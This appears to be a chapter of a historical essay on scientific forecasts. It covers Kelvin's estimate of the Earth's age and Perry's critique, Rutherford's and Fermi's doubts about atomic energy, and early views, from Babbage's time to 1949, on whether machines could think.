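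He had made his own estimate, as William Thomson, in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, a paper he read in Edinburgh in April 1862 and published in 1864. Rock gets warmer with depth, which means that heat is leaking out. Kelvin supposed that the Earth began as a solid globe at the melting point of rock, that its surface cooled quickly, and that heat from below has since escaped only by conduction, through rock of the same kind all the way down. Just after the surface cools, the temperature rises very steeply with depth. As the cooling spreads inwards the rise becomes gentler, so its present steepness reveals how long the cooling has lasted:

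*t* = *V*² / (π*κG*²)

Here *t* is the time in years, *V* is how much hotter the rock initially was than the surface, *G* is the present rise in temperature per foot of depth, and *κ* measures how readily heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took *V* as 7,000 °F, *G* as 0.02 °F per foot (1 °F in 50 feet), and *κ* as 400 square feet a year.

1. *V*² is 49,000,000.
2. *G*² is 0.0004, so π*κG*² is 3.1416 × 400 × 0.0004, or about 0.503.
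3. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 97.5 million years. Kelvin rounded slightly differently and printed 98 million.

The estimated age depends on the squares of *V* and *G*, so small uncertainties in them become large uncertainties in the age. A starting temperature of 10,000 °F gives 200 million years. Measurements of *G* ranged from 1 °F in 110 feet to 1 °F in 15 feet, which give about 470 million and 9 million years. Kelvin therefore allowed a wide range. He thought it very probable that the Earth had solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago, and he admitted that scientists were "very ignorant" of how rock behaves at high temperatures. The range was still too narrow, since the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, eleven times his upper limit.

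Over the next thirty-five years he narrowed his range for the Earth's age, although nobody had measured anything in the deep interior. A separate calculation had put the Sun's age at no more than about 100 million years, and the agreement probably made him more confident of both results. In the printed version of his last lecture on the subject, in 1897, Kelvin says the Earth's age is more than 20 and less than 40 million years, and probably nearer 20. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007) gives his later figure as about 20 million years, and Carr's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* (2021) gives an upper limit of 40 million. Lindley writes that Kelvin was still offering 100 million in the 1897 lecture, which the printed text contradicts. Kelvin's upper limit had fallen from 400 million years to 40 million, and was now too low by a factor of more than a hundred.

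### Perry's objection

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, published the decisive criticism in *Nature* in 1895. He wrote that he used to tell geologist friends who asked him to check the calculation that it was hopeless to expect an arithmetical error from Kelvin. He kept Kelvin's mathematics but questioned the assumption that heat moves through the deep Earth no more easily than through the crust. If it moves more easily deep down, the interior keeps resupplying the crust with heat, and the steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface lasts much longer. Perry found that the measurements fitted any age up to two or three billion years if a solid layer 50 kilometres thick lay over a churning fluid.

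A rough calculation with Kelvin's own numbers shows why the difference is so large. The lid is 50 kilometres (164,000 feet) thick, so at 1 °F in 50 feet the fluid beneath it is now about 3,300 °F hotter than the surface. A well-stirred globe of the Earth's size, losing heat through that lid, would now cool by only about 1 °F in a million years, about half its initial rate. It would need roughly 2.2 billion years to cool from 7,000 °F to its present temperature. In Kelvin's model, 98 million years of cooling has removed heat from little more than the outermost hundred miles, and nearly all the Earth's heat remains below.

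Kelvin at first conceded to Perry that he should perhaps have set his upper limit at 4,000 million years instead of 400 million, which would have been close to the true age. But he soon returned to his old position. In Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, he cites new evidence that rock does not conduct heat better when it is hot. That was a fair answer to one version of Perry's argument, but it did not address the possibility that the Earth's interior flows.

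Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because the tides showed that the Earth was as rigid as steel. Perry replied that rock could be rigid from day to day and still flow over a thousand million years. He gave the example of cobbler's wax, which is hard to the touch, because he knew Kelvin liked to demonstrate that bullets sink through a layer of it in a year. Kelvin, and apparently everyone else, missed the point. Modern calculations of slow flow in the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust, support Perry.

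Kelvin's reputation made the criticism harder to press. Perry told the physicist P. G. Tait, Kelvin's close ally, that he was so used to looking up to both men that he felt "more or less of an idiot" for doubting them. The geologist Archibald Geikie was less hesitant in 1892, when he told the British Association that the rock record required more time than the physicists would allow, and that they must have assumed or overlooked something that would eventually undermine their conclusions. He could not identify the flaw, but his own evidence against their answer was strong enough to justify doubting the argument.

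Kelvin got the Earth's age wrong mainly because he assumed that its heat escapes by conduction alone. Popular accounts blame his ignorance of radioactivity, which *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, for example, calls the major problem with his estimate. Later scientists did prove his figure wrong by using radioactive decay to date rocks. Decay also releases heat, which Kelvin had left out, but England, Molnar and Richter (2007), in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth*, show that this omission does not explain his error. The decay is spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick, and in 100 million years conduction can bring heat to the surface from only the top 100 kilometres or so, about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume. If Kelvin had included radioactive heat and kept his other assumptions, his answer would hardly have changed. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture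 of Rutherford's geophysicists*, agrees that the main error was the assumption about conduction. A missing source of energy does explain Kelvin's mistake about the Sun, which runs on nuclear fusion.

Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age used the same mathematics as his 1854 cable theory. Charge spreads along a submarine cable by the same equation as heat through rock, so in both cases the time required grows with the square of the distance. Engineers could measure a cable's copper and insulation, and they learned within a few years whether their design worked. Nobody could sample the deep Earth, and Kelvin got no such feedback while he was narrowing his range.

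### What the list supports

| Date | Forecast | Closeness to his own work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1854 | Delay on a cable grows with the square of its length | His own research | Right |
| 1879 | Niagara will power a large area | Close | Right |
| 1896 | No faith in flight except by balloon | Distant | Wrong |
| 1897 | Factories should stay within ten miles of Niagara, or thirty at most | Close | Wrong, too cautious |
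| 1897 | Industry will use all of Niagara's water | Close on the engineering only | Wrong so far, too bold |
| 1897 | Oxygen will run out before coal | Distant | Wrong, from a false assumption |
| 1890s to 1902 | Direct current is better for long lines | Close | Wrong for his time |
| 1902 | Power will travel 300 miles (stated as a hope) | Close | Right |
| 1902 | Wireless will soon cross the oceans | Fairly close | Right |
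| 1902 | Windmills will take over when coal is gone | Distant | Conditions not met |

Kelvin was right in four of these ten forecasts and wrong in five, and one is still open. He does not look like a habitual pessimist, since he backed the telegraph, Niagara and Marconi early, and some of his mistakes came from expecting too much. The list mildly supports the idea that he judged better close to his own work, but he also misjudged transmission distances and direct current, which he knew well. His errors are more alike in their reasoning than in their subjects. In several of them he calculated correctly from the quantities he had chosen but gave too little weight to what he had left out, such as the transformer, the plants that never became coal, or the slow flow of rock.

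Kelvin was weakest on new subjects he had not helped develop. In 1906, aged eighty-two, he argued in *The Times* that radium was not an element changing into others. The chemist Frederick Soddy replied that the opinions of people who had not worked with radioactive materials deserved less weight than those of people who had. Rutherford, who had spent a day listening to Kelvin on radium, wrote to his wife that he admired Kelvin's confidence about a subject he had taken so little trouble to learn.

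Ten forecasts are too few to prove any of this, and counting everything Kelvin said about power transmission as one forecast would change the proportions. The ten are also not a random sample. Three come from one American tour in 1902, when his hosts were often electrical businessmen and reporters wanted something bold to print. Others survive because a biographer found them interesting, and an unknown number of dull, correct ones have probably been lost. Kelvin's age also complicates the comparison, since he was thirty when he worked out the theory of the cable and seventy-two when he wrote to Baden-Powell about flying machines.

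## Why did Rutherford and Fermi doubt atomic energy?

Rutherford thought Kelvin had talked confidently about radium without learning the subject. Rutherford and Fermi, by contrast, were leading specialists in the field they were judging, so lack of expertise does not explain their doubts about atomic energy. When Rutherford dismissed atomic energy in 1933, he had already discovered the atomic nucleus, and he ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where James Chadwick had found the neutron the year before. Fermi had just won the Nobel Prize for his experiments with neutrons when he gave a chain reaction one chance in ten in 1939.

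A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter a nucleus that would repel a proton. When a neutron enters a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split into two lighter ones, a process called fission. Each fission releases about 200 million electron volts, while the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). Fission also frees some neutrons. If at least one of them, on average, splits another nucleus, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. This can produce heat for a power station if it is held steady, or a nuclear explosion if it grows fast enough.

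### What Rutherford ruled out

Rutherford spoke at the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, more than five years before anyone knew of fission. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, in Rutherford's laboratory, had split lithium nuclei into pairs of helium nuclei by using a machine to fire protons at them. Newspapers had promised boundless energy and an end to drudgery. Badash and colleagues quote Rutherford as replying that anyone who said we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine.

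Rutherford had a good reason to doubt atomic energy. When protons from an accelerator split lithium nuclei, each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experiment used about six million times as much energy as it released. Rutherford was right about that accelerator, and no later one has turned the reaction into a power source.

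The reports differ on whether Rutherford limited his claim to present means. *The Times* of 12 September, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), has him call "these processes" a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy. It applies the word "moonshine" to anyone looking for power in the transformation of atoms, without mentioning present knowledge. A cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) includes no conditions at all and says that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. A page from A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, reproduced in the archive file *England 1933*, quotes Rutherford as saying of obtaining commercially valuable atomic energy that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller remembered a talk in which Rutherford scornfully repeated for twenty minutes or more that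 it would never happen. But Teller placed the talk at a meeting of American physicists, so he may have been thinking of another occasion or misremembering this one.

Rutherford probably said both things, a firm judgment about the known methods and a looser guess about the future. He still considered the question open in January 1936, when he repeated in a lecture that accelerators looked unpromising but added that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity for little energy. A chain reaction does that, because each fission supplies neutrons for the next. Rutherford had identified what was needed, but he died in 1937, the year before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission.

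### Other doubters, and some believers

Einstein expressed doubts during a visit to Pittsburgh in December 1934, and a newspaper ran the headline "Atom Energy Hope is Spiked by Einstein". A headline writer chose those words, so they are weak evidence of how strongly Einstein expressed his doubts.

Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech and a Nobel laureate in physics, gave a fuller argument some time between 1927 and Rutherford's speech in 1933. He was angry with writers who frightened the public with talk of scientists blowing up the globe, and he believed that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork". He also relied on measurements of atomic masses, which showed that only heavy, radioactive elements such as uranium would release energy by breaking up. These elements make up less than one per cent of matter. Badash and colleagues point out that he overlooked the energy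 released when light nuclei join together, and that one per cent of the minable crust is a great deal of material.

Other scientists made forecasts in the same years, and Badash and colleagues collect many of them. The table gives a selection.

| Date | Scientist | Opinion of usable atomic energy | Method in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Francis Aston, who measured atomic masses | Perhaps humanity's greatest achievement to come | Turning hydrogen into helium |
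| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | Inevitable, either soon or after a century | None named |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | Will come, but after travel to the Moon | None named |
| 1933 | Ernest Lawrence, accelerator builder | Uncertain, "purely a matter of marksmanship" | Hitting more nuclei |
| 1934 | Lev Landau, theoretical physicist | Achievable if a reaction started by neutrons releases more neutrons | Neutron reactions |
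| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie, nuclear physicist | Confident | Explosive chain reactions |
| 1935 | Arthur Eddington, astrophysicist | A dream for idle moments | None named |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr, atomic and nuclear physicist | More remote as knowledge advanced | Violent impacts on nuclei |

Some specialists expected atomic energy and others doubted it. Landau's forecast was the best because he named the condition that atomic energy depended on, and that condition turned out to hold. Several of the scientists who expected atomic energy were right but gave poor reasons or none. Lawrence thought the problem was hitting nuclei accurately enough, but that approach never produced useful power, and no power station yet runs on the hydrogen reaction Aston described. Haldane expected people to reach the moon before they harnessed atomic energy, but the first reactor ran more than a quarter of a century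 before the first moon landing.

### Did Rutherford privately think otherwise?

In a passage quoted by Backreaction, the historian of science John Jenkin suggests that Rutherford knew neutrons might unlock nuclear energy and adopted "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon. If Jenkin is right, the moonshine remark concealed what Rutherford really thought and is weak evidence of how well he forecast.

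Some evidence suggests that Rutherford took the possibility of atomic energy seriously. In February 1916, during the First World War, he told a public meeting he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also mentions this fear. At a Royal Society social event around 1930, he told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclei might some day matter to the country's defence. Hankey thought he meant it, but Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether Rutherford was voicing a real intuition or making conversation.

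The evidence that Rutherford wasn't concealing his real view seems stronger to me than one remark at a party. He expressed the same doubts privately, writing to an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, not to be alarmed, because if atomic disintegration had been feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". He wrote that letter before the neutron was discovered, so he could have changed his mind later. But he had called control over radioactive decay unpromising as early as 1914, and *The Power of the Atom*, a newspaper report from the 1920s, describes him as doubting that anyone could tame the atom. His 1936 lecture is also hard to reconcile with a policy of concealment, since he told a public audience which particle to watch.

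Rutherford may well have had a small private hope or fear that atomic energy would prove practical. But his calculation about protons and lithium was correct whatever his motive, and he had no discovery to hide.

### Szilard's answer

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin after the Reichstag fire, was in London when he read a newspaper report of the speech, which annoyed him. He later recalled that he was waiting for a traffic light near Southampton Row when he imagined an element that would absorb one neutron and emit two. In a large enough mass of it, one neutron would become two, then four, then eight. About eighty doublings would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium, although Szilard did not yet have uranium in mind.

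Popular accounts date Szilard's idea to 12 September, the day *The Times* printed its report. In *England 1933*, Szilard could not say whether the meeting had been in August, September or October. According to Badash and colleagues, he first took Rutherford a scheme that used only charged particles. Rutherford knew how seldom such particles hit anything, and he was so exasperated that he complained to the first person he met in the corridor. Szilard told Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out. The rebuff may have turned Szilard's thoughts to neutrons. He probably had the idea within days or weeks of the speech, but the exact date comes from later retellings.

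Szilard filed a patent application in 1934 and had the British Admiralty keep it secret. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog finds neither a bomb nor a working reactor in it. One of Szilard's schemes passes energy back and forth between carbon and beryllium using a double neutron, a particle nobody had observed. In another, a beryllium nucleus absorbs one neutron and releases two, but this reaction consumes energy. Szilard thought beryllium was promising partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. The blog concludes that a physicist would have been reasonable to dismiss the scheme in 1934 or 1935, and that Szilard's main advantage was that he had thought about chain reactions before anyone else needed to.

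Szilard nearly gave up that advantage. After beryllium and then indium failed, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. In *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, Herbert Anderson, a young physicist who worked with Fermi at Columbia University, dates Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission to the next day. Five weeks later, Szilard cabled London to disregard his letter.

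### "Nuts!"

Fermi reached New York in January 1939, a refugee from Fascist Italy. In Rome he had split uranium without knowing it. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he had covered his samples with aluminium foil to block their natural radiation, and the foil also stopped the fission fragments. The chemist Ida Noddack had sent him a paper suggesting fission, but he found the idea too speculative.

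When Szilard heard of fission, he expected it to release neutrons and feared that Germany would build a bomb. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi that any evidence of these neutrons should stay secret. A few days later Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission would release neutrons and that someone could then make a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying.

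All of this comes from Szilard, who told the story on tape some twenty years later. The printed version is in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. An unedited transcript, *America 1938 through November 1940*, has nearly the same words, so the editors did not embellish the scene. Both versions still rest on the memory of one party to the quarrel, so the transcript does not independently confirm his account. The outline is believable, but the exact figure is less certain than its frequent quotation suggests.

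The surrounding dates do fit. Fermi was back from a conference in Washington by 29 January, and Szilard says that after the conversation he wrote a letter, which is dated 2 February. Physicists had therefore known about fission for a few weeks when Fermi gave his opinion. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, which retells the episode for readers concerned about AI, goes straight from the street crossing in 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!", so a reader could easily think Fermi had had years to consider the idea he was rejecting.

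Fermi estimated a ten per cent chance that a chain reaction in uranium would work at all. He gave no date, and the estimate did not concern a bomb.

### Counting the neutrons

Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released, which nobody had measured. The most common kind of uranium nucleus has 92 protons and 146 neutrons. Barium and krypton, a typical pair of fragments, also have 92 protons between them, but their most common kinds have only 130 neutrons. The fragments therefore start with at least sixteen neutrons too many. They can lose this surplus by turning neutrons into protons through ordinary radioactive decay or by emitting neutrons, and only emitted neutrons could feed a chain reaction.

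Fermi knew about the surplus and mentioned it in Washington on 26 January as a reason to expect free neutrons, but he could not tell from it how many would escape. "Nothing known then guaranteed the emission of neutrons," Anderson writes. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reports an account that Fermi estimated how large a hole a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan. He then decided that such an explosion would not happen, because fission seemed unlikely to release enough neutrons.

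A chain reaction has enough neutrons to sustain itself if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission causes another fission. The rest escape, or other nuclei absorb them. If this average is *k*, one fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions after *n* generations, so a small difference in the number of neutrons per fission determines whether the reaction grows or dies out. With *k* at 1.1, one fission leads to nearly 14,000 in the hundredth generation. With *k* at 0.9, fewer than three chains in 100,000 would still be continuing by then, on average.

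Neutrons released by fission were hard to detect because an experimenter also needs neutrons to cause fission and must tell the two apart. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and put it inside a block of beryllium, which then gave off slow neutrons. Any fast neutrons from the uranium therefore had to come from fission. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected them after one afternoon's work. Fermi and Anderson were running a different experiment, using a source of fast neutrons. Szilard objected that some of the neutrons they counted might have been knocked out of nuclei without fission, so Fermi and Anderson repeated the experiment with his source and got the same result. In Paris, Joliot-Curie, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski also found the neutrons, and they published first.

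Early estimates ranged from about 2 to 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. The Columbia group estimated about 2, which according to Weart made a chain reaction look barely possible.

Fermi and Szilard were then too optimistic. That spring they tested uranium in water, which slows neutrons so they split uranium more readily. They found that the uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, and concluded that uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons. Using less water would not help, because the uranium would then absorb more neutrons without splitting. Szilard gave up on water and turned to graphite.

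The work went slowly for lack of money. Szilard recalled that nobody in the United States was experimenting on chain reactions between June 1939 and April 1940. By March 1940 John Dunning and Alfred Nier had shown that slow neutrons split the rare uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Atomic Archive's *Early American Work on Fission* notes that Fermi had guessed they split the common uranium-238. He still kept trying to get a chain reaction from natural uranium. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, his pile of uranium and graphite sustained one, as he had been sure it would.

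### Was ten per cent an error?

Fermi's Brier score of 0.81 rests on a single event, so it cannot show that he was badly calibrated. The outcome does count slightly against his forecast of 10 per cent, since it favours a forecast of 50 per cent by a likelihood ratio of five to one. That ratio is too small to establish which forecast the evidence of January 1939 supported.

Fermi's ten per cent estimate looks low if it referred only to whether fission would release some neutrons. Szilard immediately thought this very likely. Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" to a colleague that fission was impossible, but within minutes of seeing the evidence he suggested that it should release neutrons. Fermi had the same information. His estimate is easier to defend if it meant the chance that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction and that a builder could keep them from being wasted.

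A critic might add that Fermi should have considered that engineers can create conditions not found in nature. Otto Frisch, who helped to explain fission, at first reasoned that a chain reaction must be impossible because uranium deposits still exist. Rutherford had made a similar argument to Smithells about the survival of the whole planet. But ore contains impurities that absorb neutrons, and a builder can purify the metal and surround it with graphite. It was also unsafe to assume that chain reactions had never occurred in nature, since French scientists discovered in 1972 that uranium at Oklo in Gabon had sustained one nearly two billion years ago. This is a fair objection to Frisch's argument, but neither Szilard nor Anderson says that Fermi used that argument.

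Another argument is that the chance of success must have been well above ten per cent, because several materials could sustain a chain reaction and only one had to work. Uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium all can. By 1945 the Americans had made bombs from both uranium-235 and plutonium, which suggests that their success was not just luck.

I think the reply is stronger here. The candidates were not independent, because the plutonium came from reactors that ran on the uranium-235 in natural uranium. Uranium-235 is the only isotope that slow neutrons readily split and that survives in the ground in useful amounts. Only about one per cent of the Earth's original stock remains, and if it had decayed somewhat faster, neither route would have been available in the 1940s. Fermi also could not have counted these routes in January 1939, so listing them as reasons for confidence at that time is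 hindsight. Bohr first suggested the role of uranium-235 that February. The Princeton physicist Louis Turner raised the possibility of what became plutonium in 1940, and Szilard admitted in his unedited account that neither he nor Fermi had thought of it.

Fermi could still have raised his estimate to allow for methods nobody had thought of, though it is hard to say by how much. Uranium was at least the third element Szilard had hoped to use, and the first two had failed. Twenty or thirty per cent might have been a better estimate than ten, but the case does not show that Fermi made a gross mistake. His estimate also left more room for surprise than Millikan's claim that creation was foolproof.

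### Two ways of being conservative

Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking every precaution.

Rabi's remark about pneumonia belongs to this second question. He did not offer a better figure than ten per cent. He objected to the word "remote", because a patient can accept the doctor's estimate in full and still be right to seek treatment. In general, a precaution that would completely prevent a harm is worth taking if

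*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* the loss it would cause and *C* the cost of the precaution. At ten per cent, the precaution pays whenever the loss would be more than ten times its cost. A German atomic bomb would have met that test against almost any cost to physicists, but only if secrecy would have prevented it, and a chain reaction did not guarantee a bomb. Fermi could therefore have kept his estimate and still agreed to Szilard's request, or refused it because he expected secrecy to fail.

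Fermi took the possibility seriously enough to test it. On 29 January, around the time he said "Nuts!", Anderson's notebook listed the experiments Fermi wanted to do at once, and the two of them started. Measuring the neutrons was the easiest way to find out instead of guessing. He was less active outside the laboratory. He met Navy representatives in March but did not press the case hard, and he spent the summer in Michigan working on cosmic rays, which Invention & Technology takes as a sign that he felt no urgency.

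Fermi resisted secrecy, but his low estimate of the chance of a chain reaction cannot have been his only reason. By the middle of March he had seen the neutrons himself, and he still wanted to publish because he thought openness was basic to scientific morality. He gave way when Szilard and Teller outvoted him, saying that this was after all a democracy. When news came that the French had published, he insisted there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the number of neutrons per fission had not yet appeared in print. George Pegram, the head of the department, decided in favour of publishing.

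Szilard later said that "on matters scientific or technical there was rarely any disagreement" between him and Fermi (quoted in Byers, 2002, *Fermi and Szilard*). They quarreled about what to do in the face of war. According to Byers, Fermi did not believe until about 1941 that anyone could build a bomb. Many physicists shared that doubt, and it was justified for the bomb they were imagining, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons.

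Szilard himself sometimes confused whether a chain reaction would work with whether to prepare for one. When he decided in the summer of 1939 that natural uranium and graphite would work, he had calculations but little hard evidence. Anderson recalls him arguing that any other assumption would be too risky, which was a good reason to prepare for a chain reaction but not evidence that one would work. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Anderson measured how carbon affects neutrons and found that graphite would work.

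## What did scientists before 1956 expect of thinking machines?

Kelvin designed calculating machines, and Fermi used some of the first electronic computers, but no forecast about machine intelligence by either man is known. Several other scientists, including some who had built computers, made forecasts before 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name. The best-known forecast, by the British mathematician Alan Turing, is precise enough to score part by part.

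### Kelvin's pulleys and Fermi's letter

The tide at a port is the sum of many regular rises and falls, each with its own period. The Moon causes one that repeats every 12 hours 25 minutes, and the Sun causes one that repeats every 12 hours. In symbols,

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ + *A*₁cos(*ω*₁*t* + *φ*₁) + *A*₂cos(*ω*₂*t* + *φ*₂) + …

where *h* is the height of the water at time *t* and *h*₀ its average level. For each component, *A* is its size, *ω* its speed and *φ* the point in its cycle where it starts. The Moon's and Sun's components come into step about every fifteen days, which gives the highest tides. To tabulate ten components for every hour of a year, a clerk would have to work out 87,600 values and then add them up.

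Kelvin's tide predictor did the adding with a wire. The AMS's *Fourier Analysis of Ocean Tides III* explains the mechanism:

1. The operator turns a crank, which drives a gear for each component at a speed proportional to that component's own.
2. A pin on each gear moves a pulley up and down. The pin's distance from the centre sets the size of the movement, and its starting angle sets the point in the cycle.
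3. A single wire, fixed at one end, runs over and under all the pulleys in turn and holds a pen at the other end. When a pulley moves an inch, the wire on both sides of it shifts by an inch, so the pen moves two inches. The pen's total movement is twice the sum of the pulleys' movements.
4. The crank also pulls paper past the pen, which draws the tide as a curve.

INCOIS's *William Thomson's tide predicter* reprints a passage in which Kelvin credited the wire in his tide-predicting machine to Beauchamp Tower, an engineer who shared his train to a scientific meeting in 1872. Kelvin's first machine combined ten tidal components and drew a year of tides for one harbour in about four hours, according to the Science Museum Group's *William Thomson's Tide Predicting Machine, 1872*. A German machine of the same type, built in 1938, handled 62 components and stayed in use until a digital computer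 replaced it in the 1960s.

Kelvin also designed a harmonic analyser, which did the reverse job of finding the size of each component from a recorded curve. He said its purpose was to substitute "brass for brain" in the great mechanical labour of calculation, a phrase Rowlett (2014) used as a title. Kelvin was describing a machine that could do only one kind of arithmetic, though out of context the phrase sounds like a forecast about thinking machines. *The Life of William Thomson, Baron Kelvin of Largs* (Thompson, 1910) has a chapter on Kelvin's opinions, on subjects from spiritualism to vivisection. Its detailed list of contents has no heading on machines that think, which is only weak evidence that he never discussed them.

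Fermi used machines to calculate for much of his later career. At Los Alamos he devised a small brass trolley that traced the random paths of neutrons across a scale drawing. After the laboratory finished its electronic computer, MANIAC, in 1952, he worked with John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and the programmer Mary Tsingou to simulate a vibrating string whose parts did not pull exactly in proportion to how far they stretched. They expected the energy to spread among all the string's modes of vibration, but most of it kept returning to the mode where it had started.

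MacTutor's *Enrico Fermi's letter about computers* prints the advice Fermi sent to the University of Pisa on 11 August 1954, a few months before he died. He thought that building a computer was "by far the best" use for the university's research money. He expected fast calculation to create so much demand that one machine would soon not be enough. He was right about the demand, but he did not say in the letter whether a computer could think.

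### What Airy rejected

In September 1842 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Henry Goulburn, asked the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, whether the government should spend more money on Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Airy writes in *Autobiography of Sir George Biddell Airy* that he went into the matter fully and answered that the machine was "worthless". On 16 September he also asked the astronomer John Herschel for a second opinion (*Letter, from George Biddell Airy to Sir John Herschel*, Royal Society archive). Herschel then drafted eleven pages of advice to Goulburn.

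The machine was the Difference Engine, which produced mathematical tables by repeated addition. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, are 3, 5 and 7 apart, and each of these gaps is 2 larger than the last. An operator who sets the wheels to 1, 3 and 2 can therefore get every later square by adding. Many other functions behave like this over short stretches, but somebody has to work out new starting numbers for each stretch.

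Maurice Wilkes, who headed the Computer Laboratory at Cambridge, defends the government's decision. The Swedish printer Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard built two working difference engines on Babbage's principle. Wilkes (1991) reports in *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines* that one went to an observatory in Albany, New York, and the other to the Registrar-General's office in London, which used it for a volume of life tables. Both did what their makers intended but soon fell out of use. Airy's judgment about the usefulness of such a machine was sound for making tables. He knew the work well, since by 1844 he was employing sixteen human "computers" on observations of the Moon alone.

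The Computer History Museum's *George Biddell Airy* describes Airy's case as reasoned but confined to practical tables, mainly at Greenwich, and Airy himself as blind to the wider mathematical possibilities. Since 1834 Babbage had been designing a much more ambitious machine, the Analytical Engine, which would have taken its instructions from punched cards and could in principle have evaluated any formula. In a manuscript of 1837, quoted in *Automatic Computation*, he imagined such engines in "the capitals and universities of the world", and elsewhere he predicted that the burden of arithmetic would eventually hold science back unless machines relieved it. He was right, though it took more than a century. But he never asked the government to pay for the Analytical Engine, so Airy was not rejecting the computer in 1842. Wilkes calls the charge that the decision delayed the digital computer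 "sheer nonsense".

### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace published her notes on the Analytical Engine in 1843, with her translation of an article about it by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. She had worked closely with its designer, Charles Babbage, but was judging only a design, since nobody had built the engine. She thought it could do more than sums, and might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form.

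The procedures in Lovelace's notes show that by "ordering" the Analytical Engine to perform, she meant that a person would arrange every step in advance. Wilkes points out that the procedures list the arithmetical steps much as a modern program does, but where steps must repeat, they have only a bracketed instruction for the reader to repeat operations 13 to 23.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave the argument its usual name, "Lady Lovelace's objection". One of his replies was that machines often surprised him. He admitted that a critic could attribute the surprise to his own mind rather than the machine, and a critic could say the same about Fermi's vibrating string. His better answer was that Lovelace had described the machines she had evidence about. A later machine might learn from experience, and then its programmer would not have ordered each thing it did.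 Lovelace's claim was about principle, and she gave no date. No experiment has settled it, because whether a machine that learns also originates anything depends on what "originate" means.

### Hartree and Jefferson

The mathematical physicist Douglas Hartree was a leading British expert on calculating machines. In the 1930s he had built one largely from Meccano, a children's construction set, and in 1946 he ran a problem on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, in the United States. That November he wrote to *The Times* to object to newspaper talk of "electronic brains". He argued that a computer replaces the labour of carrying out a calculation but not the thought needed to organise it.

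In a 1949 book that Turing quotes with approval, Hartree denied only that the machines of the time, built or planned, could think for themselves or learn. He called it a "stimulating and exciting question" whether electronic equipment could do so in principle.

Hartree's supposed forecast of demand for computers is less certain. Vivian Bowden, whom the manufacturer Ferranti hired around 1950 to sell its computers, recalled Hartree telling him that the three machines then being built in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester would do all the calculations Britain would ever need. Bowden's account appeared in *American Scientist* in 1970, some twenty years after the conversation, and as a salesman he may have embellished it. Still, a first-hand account is better support than most remarks of this kind have. If Hartree said it, he was badly wrong, probably because he was thinking of scientific calculation.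 The catering company J. Lyons was already building a computer for office work, which went into regular use in 1951.

Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where engineers had recently built a computer, was an expert on brains but not on programming. In a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons in June 1949, he said that we could not agree that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of "thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. He also predicted that the Royal Society would never have to turn its rooms into garages for machines elected as Fellows.

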